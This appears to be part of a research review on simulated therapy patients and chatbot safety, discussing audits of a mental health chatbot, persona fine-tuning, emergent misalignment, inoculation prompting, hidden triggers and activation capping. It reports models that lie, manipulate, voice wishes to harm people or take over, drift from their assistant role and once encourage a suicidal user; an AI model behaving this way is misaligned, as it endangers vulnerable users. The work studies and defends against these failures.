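Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot fails in 60% of conversations with manic users planning something risky, and that these make up 1 in 1,000 of all conversations. It fails in only 5% of conversations with lonely users seeking reassurance, but these make up 1 in 20. The manic users then add 0.06 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and the lonely users add 0.25. A test that weighted both groups equally would give an average failure rate of 32.5%, which might lead the developer to work on the rarer problem first.

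SIM-VAIL gives its 30 profiles equal weight and doesn't estimate how common such users are. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their findings a "risk floor" because real patients are more varied than 30 profiles. That description fits the range of possible failures, since the test surely missed some, but not the failure rate, which could be lower among real users who aren't trying to make the chatbot fail.

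Estimating how often a chatbot fails in practice requires real conversations. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. When a random sample of *n* conversations contains no failures, the true failure rate is very likely below 3 ÷ *n*. The share of all Ash conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm and Ash provides no crisis resources is therefore very likely below about 0.5%.

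That is reassuring about Ash's users in general, most of whom weren't in danger. The evidence about those who were comes from only six conversations. All six were successes, but that is compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%.

The larger part of the audit used an AI judge to search 20,000 conversations. The judge flagged 800, of which Ash's separate safety filter had already caught 456. Clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of the rest. The chatbot had provided crisis resources in all but three of these 80, and those three involved self-harm. The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800. But many of the 800 were false alarms, and the rate among the 80 confirmed cases that the filter had missed was 3.8%.

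The audit checked only whether users received crisis resources, so it wouldn't reveal the gradual encouragement of delusions or dependence that SIM-VAIL tests for. It also could be done only after real people had used the chatbot, when any harm had already happened. Simulated users can expose some failures before release, even if they can't reliably show how often those failures occur.

Real conversations can show developers what their simulated users are missing. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, in which red meant "about to do it". The user explained the code and then wrote in it, but those messages didn't trigger the safety filter. Developers could give a simulated user a similar code and test whether a chatbot still interprets it correctly later in the conversation.

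## Does training a model to play a harmful person change it elsewhere?

If fine-tuning a model to play a difficult persona also changes its behavior outside the role, that matters mainly when the model has other uses. A counseling school might fine-tune one small model to play resistant clients and, to save money, also have it give students feedback or answer their questions about medication. Researchers have fine-tuned models on film villains' lines, depressed people's choices and manipulative answers to questionnaires, and the changes went beyond the training examples. Those experiments resemble the training of a simulated patient fairly loosely, so the school's model may not change in the same way.

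### Ninety-five characters

In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), Zhao, Hu and colleagues made 95 copies of the small model Llama 3 8B and fine-tuned each one to play a different character. They then gave every copy 520 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge whether it explicitly refused. The original model had refused 98.46% of the requests. The fine-tuned copies refused 74.78% on average. The researchers treat this percentage as a safety score, and it varied a lot with the character:

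| Character | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Queen Catherine, a shrewd but compassionate ruler | 94.0% |
| Stephen Hawking, the physicist | 88.9% |
| Gaston, the vain hunter in *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street* | 23.5% |

Fine-tuning itself probably caused part of the decline, whatever the character. Earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and even the copy that played Hawking refused less often than the original. But that doesn't explain why the copy that played Krueger refused so much less than the one that played Hawking. The size of the decline also depended on the model. Averaged over ten characters, fine-tuning cut refusals by 22 percentage points in Llama, 11 in Qwen 2.5 and 6 in Gemma 2.

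The score is a rough measure of harm, because every answer that isn't an explicit refusal counts against the model. When a user asked what would happen if he gave his mother bleach to drink, a model fine-tuned to play Gaston called it "a sight to see". The reply is callous, but it wouldn't help anyone poison her. The models also answered in character, so the test shows that learning a role can weaken safety training, but not how a model would behave after a user told it to stop being Gaston.

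The researchers' remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT), tries to identify the most damaging training examples in advance. The original model computes how likely it would be to give each reply under two prompts. One describes the character, and the other adds instructions to be dishonest and ignore morality and the law. Each prompt gets a score:

score = log(probability of the reply with the prompt ÷ probability without any prompt)

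If the prompt with the unsafe instructions scores higher, the method flags the example. It flagged 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's. Training then uses all the examples, but adds a penalty when the model's predictions on flagged examples move away from the original model's.

The original Llama refused an average of 95% of requests across three collections of harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the ten characters reduced this to 73%, and SaRFT raised it to 87% without lowering the role-play score. That is a good result for entertainment, but it may not carry over to a training simulator. The role-play score measures how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, so it is a weak measure of whether a character is convincingly manipulative. Zhao and colleagues also found that Gaston's flagged lines were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest. With a simulated abuser,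 SaRFT might suppress the lines a trainee needs to practice against.

### Depressed and paranoid choices

In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) gave their models almost no language to imitate, whereas Gaston's copy had learned how Gaston talks. For depression and for paranoia, they had a language model write 1,000 examples of everyday situations, each with two healthy reactions and two that reflected a symptom from the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. Someone invited to a party might accept, or might stay home because she thinks she would only bring everyone down. Some copies of the models learned to answer with only the number of an unhealthy reaction, and others learned to choose the healthy reactions.

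The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B in this way, then had them complete sentences from a psychological test. After "I feel", the most likely words were "grateful" and "excited" in a model trained on healthy choices, and "tired" and "sad" in one trained on depressed choices. The models also took questionnaires that psychologists use to measure depression and paranoia in people. For Qwen, the probability of choosing an answer that indicates illness was as follows:

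| Reactions the model learned to choose | Depressive answers | Paranoid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Negative, but not based on a disorder | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The figures of 0.13 and 0.88 come from two models trained to make opposite choices, so the difference between them doesn't show how far training on depressed choices moved the original model. The figure of 0.32 after training on random choices may be a fairer baseline. The questionnaires also resemble the training, since in both the model picks a numbered option.

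The most useful control, generic negative training, produced nearly as many depressive answers as the depression training, so most of the "depression" could be general gloom. Basing the examples on symptoms mainly made the result more selective. The depressed model gave few paranoid answers, while the generally negative one gave many.

To find out how far the change extended, Milano and Marocco compared the healthy and unhealthy models' predictions of the next word. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

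divergence = sum over all words of *P* × log(*P* ÷ *Q*)

where *P* is a word's probability in the healthy model and *Q* its probability in the unhealthy one. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions. For depression, the divergence in Qwen was 1.10 on sentences about feelings and other people, and 0.35 on unrelated factual ones such as "The capital of France is". In Llama it was 0.88 and 0.50. The training therefore affected personal topics more, but it also changed predictions on topics that had nothing to do with mood. That doesn't mean that the models got the capital of France wrong. These averages come from only ten prompts, and Llama's margins of error overlap.

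The researchers also asked the original Qwen to "act paranoid". It played the part but kept adding reminders that it was an AI and advice to seek professional help. When the fine-tuned version was asked whether people were trying to harm it, it complained about a boss's silent treatment and friends who were spreading rumors. Nobody had asked it to play a character, so this is a clearer case of leakage than Gaston's jokes. But the comparison rests on a few examples, and a gloomy or suspicious model isn't necessarily dangerous. The results don't show whether it would give its users worse advice.

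### Manipulation from 36 questionnaire items

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models toward narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends). Psychologists call these traits, which lead people to harm others, the Dark Triad. A "model organism" here is a model that researchers deliberately make misbehave so they can study it.

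The training examples came from personality questionnaires. Each prompt contained an item, such as a claim that it's smart to flatter powerful people, and the model learned to reply that it strongly agreed or strongly disagreed, whichever gave the higher score for the trait. Machiavellianism had only 36 items and narcissism had 40. The researchers trained versions of seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and made "light" versions that learned the opposite answers.

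On a different questionnaire, the Machiavellian versions scored 4.22 out of 5 for Machiavellianism, compared with 2.73 for the original models. The researchers also posed dilemmas in which the harmful act was wrong even when judged by its consequences. The original models endorsed it 22% of the time and the Machiavellian versions 54%. In a game that rewarded lying, the original models lied in 34% of trials, and versions trained on all three traits lied in 48%. The light versions scored lower than the originals on all the Dark Triad measures, so the content of the answers affected the scores.

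These tests measured the models' answers about what they would do, and every answer was a number or a choice between two options. Han and colleagues found with agreeableness that a model's questionnaire score can change a lot without a matching change in its behavior. Lulla and colleagues also acknowledge that their models had adapted so much to short answers that they followed ordinary instructions poorly. The models' traits weren't very distinct either, as the narcissistic and psychopathic versions scored higher for Machiavellianism than for the trait they had been trained on.

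Even so, it is surprising that training on only 36 answers had any effect on how the model responds to moral dilemmas. This may be partly because the model gives the manipulative answers in its own name, rather than presenting the manipulator as someone else.

### From a bad answer to a bad character

The effects of harmful training can spread much further than this. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and in conversations unrelated to code it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples makes a model's behavior broadly harmful.

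Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced the effect in four openly available models. They fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, then asked them eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent and clearly misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, the share never exceeded 0.5%. Since both used the same kind of training, the bad content was responsible for the misalignment.

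Marks and colleagues explain the spread with the persona selection model, which treats the Assistant as one character among many. They argue that training on a reply strengthens whatever character would have given it. Someone who secretly puts a security hole in a customer's program is probably malicious, or at least sarcastic, and would behave badly in other situations too. Harmless training can spread too. Training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to say that the United States has 38 states, apparently because the text now seems to come from the nineteenth century.

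The idea is easier to see as a calculation of odds:

new odds of a malicious character = old odds × (chance that a malicious character gives this reply ÷ chance that a helpful one does)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of the model's character being malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to insert a security hole. One example of such code raises the odds to 1 to 20, and a second makes the malicious character more likely than the helpful one. Real training adjusts the weights gradually, so two examples wouldn't be enough, but each one still shifts the model toward the malicious character. If the user had asked for faulty code for a security class, a helpful programmer would have been just as likely to write it, so the odds would hardly change. Inoculation prompting, in which developers add such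 a request to the training examples, relies on this.

### Signs of a persona inside the model

Some of the evidence for this account comes from models' activations. Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into many thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. For every feature, they computed

change = average activation after training on bad advice − average after training on good advice

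Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with harm. But in all four models, features linked to sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules became stronger. Features linked to refusals, empathy, responding to a crisis and being an assistant, all of which a mental health chatbot needs, became weaker.

The researchers then added individual features to the activations of well-behaved models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature associated with an "evil" chatbot made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features chosen at random had almost no effect. In a harmfully trained Llama, strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%.

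This is good evidence that such features can cause or suppress the misbehavior, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through them. Only a fifth of the features the researchers picked out as suspicious could make a model misaligned, and the features that changed most in training weren't the ones with the most effect.

Marks and colleagues describe similar results in GPT-4o, where harmful fine-tuning strengthened a "toxic persona" feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found directions in the activations, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as evil and flattery. Prompting and fine-tuning can both move a model along the same vector, so prompted and trained characters may be more alike than Milano and Marocco's contrast suggests.

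### Is it really a persona?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of an evil persona is misleading. In their view, harmful training spreads to other prompts according to how similar they are to the training data. Before any harmful training, they recorded the original model's activations for the training prompts and took the average. For each of 822 test prompts, they then computed

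distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and that average

Finally, the researchers ran the harmful training, had another model score how evil the replies were, and grouped the test prompts by distance, with up to 20 in each group.

Across 12 combinations of model and training data, replies tended to be less evil the further the prompt was from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73. Before the training, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers grouped the prompts, which averages out a lot of noise, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, but the pattern appeared in all 12 combinations and in many layers.

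Li and colleagues argue against a persona by comparing fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. In four models, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the instructions. They conclude that the two are fundamentally different, but the correlations with the instructions varied widely, from −0.66 in Olmo 3.1, practically the same as after fine-tuning, to +0.69 in Gemma 3. A character's behavior can also depend on the situation. For example, a financial adviser who cheats clients may be pleasant in other conversations. Distance predicts where the harm will appear, but that doesn't rule out a character who tends to cause harm there.

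Two of their other results are harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same reduced misaligned answers by about half on average. They also identified a direction in the activations that they associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had selected the same persona, the rate should have fallen.

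Models trained on harmful data also differ in how they describe themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice said they were more like the misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. The models trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice chose the aligned AI every time, even though the one trained on bad security advice gave a harmful answer to 97% of questions at least once in ten attempts.

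When the researchers showed the models their own answers next to alternatives, the financial model recognized 99% of its most harmful answers as its own. The insecure-code model recognized only 14% of its most harmful answers but 97% of its harmless ones. The persona account could still be right, since someone who hides security holes would presumably also deny doing so. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that training can strengthen harmful behavior without changing the traits behind a model's description of itself. In either case, developers can't determine whether a fine-tuned simulator is safe by asking it.

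Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's general ability to keep characters apart. They had models from four families play 100 people, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and answer 30 questions about morality ten times each. For consistency, they used

robustness = 1 ÷ average standard deviation of the repeated answers

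Training models on insecure code reduced their robustness by 75% on average. Their answers also became more extreme. GPT-4o chose the top or bottom of the scale 73% of the time, up from 19%. The models did about as well as before on a test of knowledge, so a general decline in ability doesn't explain the loss of robustness.

However, training on secure code also reduced robustness by 60%, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning itself rather than from harmful data. A school that fine-tunes a model to play one type of client might therefore find that it plays the others less consistently. This isn't inevitable, since Abdulhai and colleagues improved consistency by rewarding it in training.

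The evidence that harmful training data made things worse is weaker. In one model, Qwen3, the activations for 1,000 different personas varied along fewer independent directions after training on insecure code, especially in the later layers. Shifting every persona equally toward villainy wouldn't produce that result. Costa and Vicente don't claim that collapse replaces the persona account. The Assistant persona could become more villainous while the model's characters also become less distinct, and that combination seems to fit the results better than either explanation alone.

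### How far is this from a simulated patient?

None of these studies fine-tuned a model on patient dialogues labeled as role-play and then tested how it behaved outside the role. The label may matter most. Marks and colleagues point out that a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. If every training example includes the patient's profile and an instruction to play him, a despairing or hostile reply is evidence of good acting. Without the label, the model could learn that the Assistant itself is desperate or hostile, because the patient's words would appear where the Assistant normally speaks.

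The character's behavior also matters. A resistant client like Ray, the bus driver, is evasive but not villainous. If training a model to play such clients changes how it acts elsewhere, the most likely result is a guarded or gloomy chatbot, similar to Milano and Marocco's. An abuser or a con artist is closer to the characters and traits that weakened refusals or increased lying. The greatest concern would be a system like An and colleagues' simulator of adults who groom children, which was trained on data from real offenders.

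The origin of the training text may also matter. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated their harmful features, and found many about villains, domination and abuse. They turned the documents into answers to questions, kept the human wording and fine-tuned models on them. The models often became incoherent but rarely misaligned. When the models were instead trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote on the same themes, up to 10% of a model's replies were misaligned, compared with 4% when GPT-4o mini worked from random documents. The researchers can't tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine's phrasing made the difference. Transcripts of real therapy are dialogue in human words, so they fall between the two cases. ResistClient's training data is closer to the riskier, machine-written case, because a language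 model rewrote the clients' replies.

If Li and colleagues are right about distance, leakage from a simulated patient would show up mostly in conversations that resemble therapy. A developer who tested the model only with programming questions and dangerous requests might miss it. The change could appear when a student confided that she wasn't coping, or when the model was asked to comment on a counseling transcript. Researchers call a related problem conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves well until something in the prompt resembles its training.

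A direct test wouldn't be hard to run, because ResistClient's developers have the counseling sessions both in their original form and with the resistance added. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on each version and leave a third copy unchanged. With no role in the prompt, all three would then respond to distressed users, handle harmful requests and give feedback on trainees' sessions. Any change shared by both fine-tuned copies would be a general effect of fine-tuning, and any further change in the copy trained on the resistant sessions would come from the resistance. Repeating the experiment without the role-play labels would show how much the labels protect against such changes.

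## Can the harmful persona be kept inside the simulation?

A prompted character can affect a model's behavior only within the conversation where it appears, but some training exercises continue that conversation after the role-play ends. In Castañeda's counseling class, for example, ChatGPT gives feedback with the whole role-play still in its context.

### Roles that exist only in a prompt

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured how a prompted role affects safety over conversations of more than 100 rounds. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston and the murderous computer HAL 9000. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers inserted test questions at ten points. Some were dangerous, such as how to kill a neighbor, and others only sounded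 dangerous, such as how to kill a Python script.

Early in conversations, models playing a character answered more of the dangerous questions than the same models without one, and they also refused more of the harmless ones. As the conversations went on, they refused more of the dangerous questions, and their behavior ended up close to their default. They also stayed in character less, especially when users kept asking for practical help. The conversations were well within the length these models can process, so the models still had the description of the character.

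A model prompted to play a patient is therefore likely to be least safe early in the conversation, when it is also most convincing. Most practice sessions are short, so this early period probably makes up much of them. But the models had an assigned role throughout the study, so the results can't show what happens after a student ends the role-play.

Lu and colleagues studied the same problem using models' activations. They had models answer a harmless question in character and then asked a harmful one. Models gave harmful second answers more often when their first answer had moved them further from the Assistant persona, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

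Models can also leave the Assistant persona when nobody has given them a role. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one case, a simulated user told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama encouraged them.

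This drift seems fairly easy to reverse, because a model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who arranges insider trading and readily gave unethical advice. After a series of practical questions had brought it back toward the Assistant, it refused to help with a fake passport about half the time. A request for feedback on a counseling session is also a practical task, so it would probably have the same effect. But refusing half the time is a weak safeguard, and a teacher can do better by pasting the transcript into a new chat without the patient's profile.

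Someone who runs the model on their own computers can also limit the drift with what Lu and colleagues call activation capping. At several layers, the program replaces each activation *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

where *v* is the direction of the Assistant and *h*·*v* measures how far the activation points that way. If this is above the minimum τ, nothing changes. If τ is 5 and the activation measures 3, the program adds 2 in the Assistant's direction. In two models, capping reduced harmful answers to prompts with harmful personas by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. A capped model would make a poor abuser, since the capped Qwen still played the broker but recommended legal alternatives. A developer could leave the cap off during the role-play and turn it on for the feedback.

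### The school-play argument

Starting a new chat doesn't remove the patient persona if a developer has fine-tuned the model to play it, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The main reason to think this could still be safe is Marks and colleagues' argument that a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act, rather than to bully.

Inoculation prompting applies the idea by adding a request for the bad behavior to each training example. When training on insecure code, the developer might put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example, then remove it before anyone uses the model, ideally removing the bad behavior too. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their own training, and the company has begun using it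 for Claude.

Labeling a simulated patient's lines as role-play should work the same way. If the school-play argument is right, training on the evasions of Ray, the bus driver, should teach a model about Ray without changing the Assistant's character.

The same results may instead mean that the model has learned to behave badly whenever it encounters that sentence or something like it. In ordinary tests, a model that has learned to play a role and a model with a hidden trigger would look equally safe.

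### When a prompt resembles the training

Dubiński and colleagues tried to detect conditional misalignment by asking models the same questions plainly and then with some feature of the training data added. A conditionally misaligned model misbehaves only when that feature is present.

The researchers' closest test of the school-play argument was to train GPT-4.1 on examples in which the user asked for insecure code and gave a good reason, such as teaching a security course. The trained model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When the researchers added a note that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One such answer was that women belong in the kitchen. Versions trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note.

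GPT-4o, trained on the same data, didn't clearly show the effect. With the class note, only 0.3% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.4% under a template that resembled a coding task. So the school-play argument may hold for some models and partly fail for others.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested two simpler remedies: mixing harmful examples with harmless chats, and training on harmless chats afterward. In these tests, the added feature was an instruction to format the answer as code.

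| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | At most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4.1 | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing harmless data into the training mostly hid the model's misalignment. Training on harmless data afterward removed nearly all of it, although the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in the same test.

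Another experiment used an inoculation prompt about role-play, which makes it closer to the case of a simulated patient. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, along with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions asked for answers in an unusual format, and the researchers asked for the same format in their tests. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. When every training example included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the resulting models never or almost never gave that name. They gave it nearly every time when the test prompt included the instruction.

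A teacher would want this from a simulator, since the character should appear when the instruction does. But the Hitler persona also appeared under other prompts. Given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models answered as Hitler up to 90% of the time, and others never did. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the persona. If a school trained a model in this way to play an abuser and then asked it to play a cheerful receptionist, the receptionist might show some of the abuser's behavior.

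The effect on general questions was smaller. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers to 6% of them without the instruction and 13% with it, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century might, worked much better, and the Hitler persona then returned only when a new prompt closely resembled it. The wording evidently matters a lot, but developers can't work out from two examples which wording to choose.

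Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. After GPT-4.1 was trained to answer trivia questions wrongly, restoring the inoculation prompt led it to give misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training replies itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training on replies that included reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without it. The reasoning could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer. ResistClient's training also includes reasoning about why the client resists, which might help limit the resistance to the client role, though nobody has tested this.

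### An invented word as a marker

If ordinary words can set off the behavior by accident, a developer could try marking the training examples with a word that occurs nowhere else. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added such a word to a model's vocabulary. A new word means nothing to a model, so they first trained the model on many synthetic documents about a mode, named by this word, in which AI systems may behave badly so that researchers can study them. According to the documents, AI systems behave normally outside this mode. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the mode on and tested it with the mode off.

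In tests that invited risky advice, the prepared model gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had gone through the same fine-tuning without the documents. But the prepared model's rate rose to 51% when the prompt described it as an assistant in "quarantine mode", 43% for "simulation mode" and 38% for "sandbox mode", even though none of these prompts contained the invented word. The same phrases had no effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice.

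"Simulation mode" is the kind of phrase the developer of a training tool might write in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary inoculation prompting, which takes far less work, suppressed risky advice better than their own method did. They also found that their method was unreliable in a smaller model from the same family.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, had more success by also showing the model when not to use the bad behavior. They took the 5% of examples without that behavior, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. In all six combinations of model and trait, the bad behavior appeared less often under ordinary prompts than after standard inoculation.

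They then made the inoculation prompt work only with a password, and added harmless training examples with wrong passwords. The trained models showed much less of the bad behavior when the password was wrong or missing. A training program could add the password at the start of a session and delete it from anything a student types. The researchers didn't search systematically for other prompts that might get around the password.

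Mistakenly putting bad replies under ordinary prompts increased leakage substantially, while mistakenly putting good replies under the inoculation prompt made little difference. So if it isn't clear whether a line belongs to the patient, a developer should probably label it as role-play.

### Could a conversation about feelings bring the patient back?

If a company uses the same weights for a simulated patient and a support chatbot, therapy-like conversations could trigger the patient persona in the chatbot. Nearly all the training data for the patient persona consists of conversations about someone's troubles, and a support chatbot has such conversations all day. Nobody appears to have tested this inference.

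When a model is trained to play a patient, the user is the counselor. This may offer some protection, because a user who describes his own problems to a chatbot doesn't sound much like a counselor. But a lonely user might ask whether the chatbot is tired of listening to him, or say that it seems quiet tonight, and a counselor could easily say either to a client. A model trained to play Ray might reply that it's fine and ask why he wants to know, and one trained to play an abusive partner might reply with contempt. The drift that Lu and colleagues found in therapy-like conversations makes this somewhat more plausible.

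### Learning to answer unpleasant people

Training a model on conversations with unpleasant people doesn't always make it less safe. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on conversations in which the user was blunt, skeptical and hard to please. For comparison, they trained the same models on a standard collection of empathetic conversations. They measured the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

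| Model | Jailbreaks that worked before training | After empathetic conversations | After disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 90% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 88% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 75% | 36% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 37% | 59% | 34% |

The two collections differed in more than the user's manners, so the researchers also rewrote one set of conversations in several ways. Making only the users disagreeable restored much of the safety that warmth training had removed, but the models lost their warmth. When the assistant's replies were also warm and calming, the models kept both the warmth and the restored safety. The same rewriting made models safer than ordinary warmth training did on mental health conversations.

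Cheung and Yang never trained a model to play the disagreeable person. Their results suggest that it matters whose lines a model learns. Learning to write an angry client's insults might make a model more hostile, while learning to answer them calmly trains it to stay kind under pressure. A developer with transcripts of difficult counseling sessions could train the simulated patient on the client's lines and the support chatbot on the counselor's. That might make the chatbot safer if the two don't share the weights this training changes.

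The size of the benefit is uncertain. In some of the tests, the researchers counted any answer without a recognizable refusal as harmful. This crude rule might misclassify their own example of a warm refusal, in which a user asks for torture instructions and the model says it isn't sure what he means and offers to help if he explains. They also chose disagreeableness after comparing ten personality settings on Llama with the same jailbreak test, so Llama's large improvement may partly reflect that choice.

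### Ways to keep the simulator and the assistant apart

Prompting alone is the easiest way to avoid lasting leakage. The simulation may lose little realism if the model is strong and a program controls what the patient can reveal, as in PatientAct. Fine-tuning is harder to avoid for a small model that a school runs itself. Fine-tuning produced most of ResistClient's improvement in timing its resistance.

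A school that needs fine-tuning can still keep the original model. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the program adds to them. The school could load Ray's adapter when a session begins and remove it before the feedback. Removing it restores the original model, so no prompt can trigger behavior learned from Ray's training. The program could load the wrong adapter, but that ordinary software fault is much easier to check for than a hidden trigger. I'd make this the default for any fine-tuned patient.

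*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses removable weights for a different purpose, to help one model learn something useful from data that also contains bad behavior. For example, a support chatbot might learn from Ray's sessions how bus drivers talk about their work, without learning to be evasive. The developer first trains one adapter on the bad behavior alone, then freezes it and attaches it while a second adapter learns from the mixed data. The frozen adapter already supplies the bad behavior, so training pushes the second adapter less toward it. The developer then discards the first adapter and keeps the second.

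In three setups where inoculation prompting had left unexpected triggers, the researchers found none after using the basic version of this method. That version also retained less of the useful behavior, and in versions that retained more, some triggers returned. Across all nine setups, the margins of error were too wide to show how much better the method is than the alternatives. For a school that only wants a simulated patient, this method has little advantage over removing Ray's adapter.

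Output filters, which check each reply before the user receives it, are a weaker form of separation. A filter must let a simulated abuser say "Nobody else would put up with you" but block the same line from a support chatbot, so it needs information about which role the model is playing. That information should come from the program rather than the conversation, because a user could make the conversation look like a role-play. A filter built to catch threats and insults would also miss a chatbot that had become guarded or gloomy. Filters make sense as an addition to separate weights.

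### Testing in the right contexts

If the simulator and the assistant must share weights, the developer needs to test the assistant in conversations that resemble those used to train the simulated patient. The tests could use the conditions in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which compares how models trained with inoculation prompts answer with no system prompt, with the training prompt restored, with paraphrases of that prompt, and with generic and persona-style prompts. They could also include counselor-like questions addressed to the assistant, requests to play someone pleasant, and transcripts for it to comment on.

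Choosing these prompts by their wording could miss some triggers. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the sentence restored. Some of that increase may be obedience, since the sentence is an instruction to be malicious, but less direct prompts also raised the rate.

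Kwon and colleagues then tried to predict which prompts would bring the behavior back. A prompt's similarity in meaning to the original sentence correlated with the rate of misaligned answers at 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.51 in the larger one. Similarity between the activations a prompt produced and those from training correlated more strongly, at 0.89 and 0.77. A developer with access to the activations could therefore rank thousands of ordinary support conversations by how similar their activations are to those from the patient's training, and test the closest ones first. They studied only one family of models, so this method can identify likely triggers but can't rule out others.

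A small test would probably miss the 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers that were still misaligned. If each answer had that chance of being misaligned, a developer who collected 80 answers would have about a 72% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one misaligned answer, the developer would need about 730 answers, all in the right context.

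## How could the simulators be misused or hurt people?

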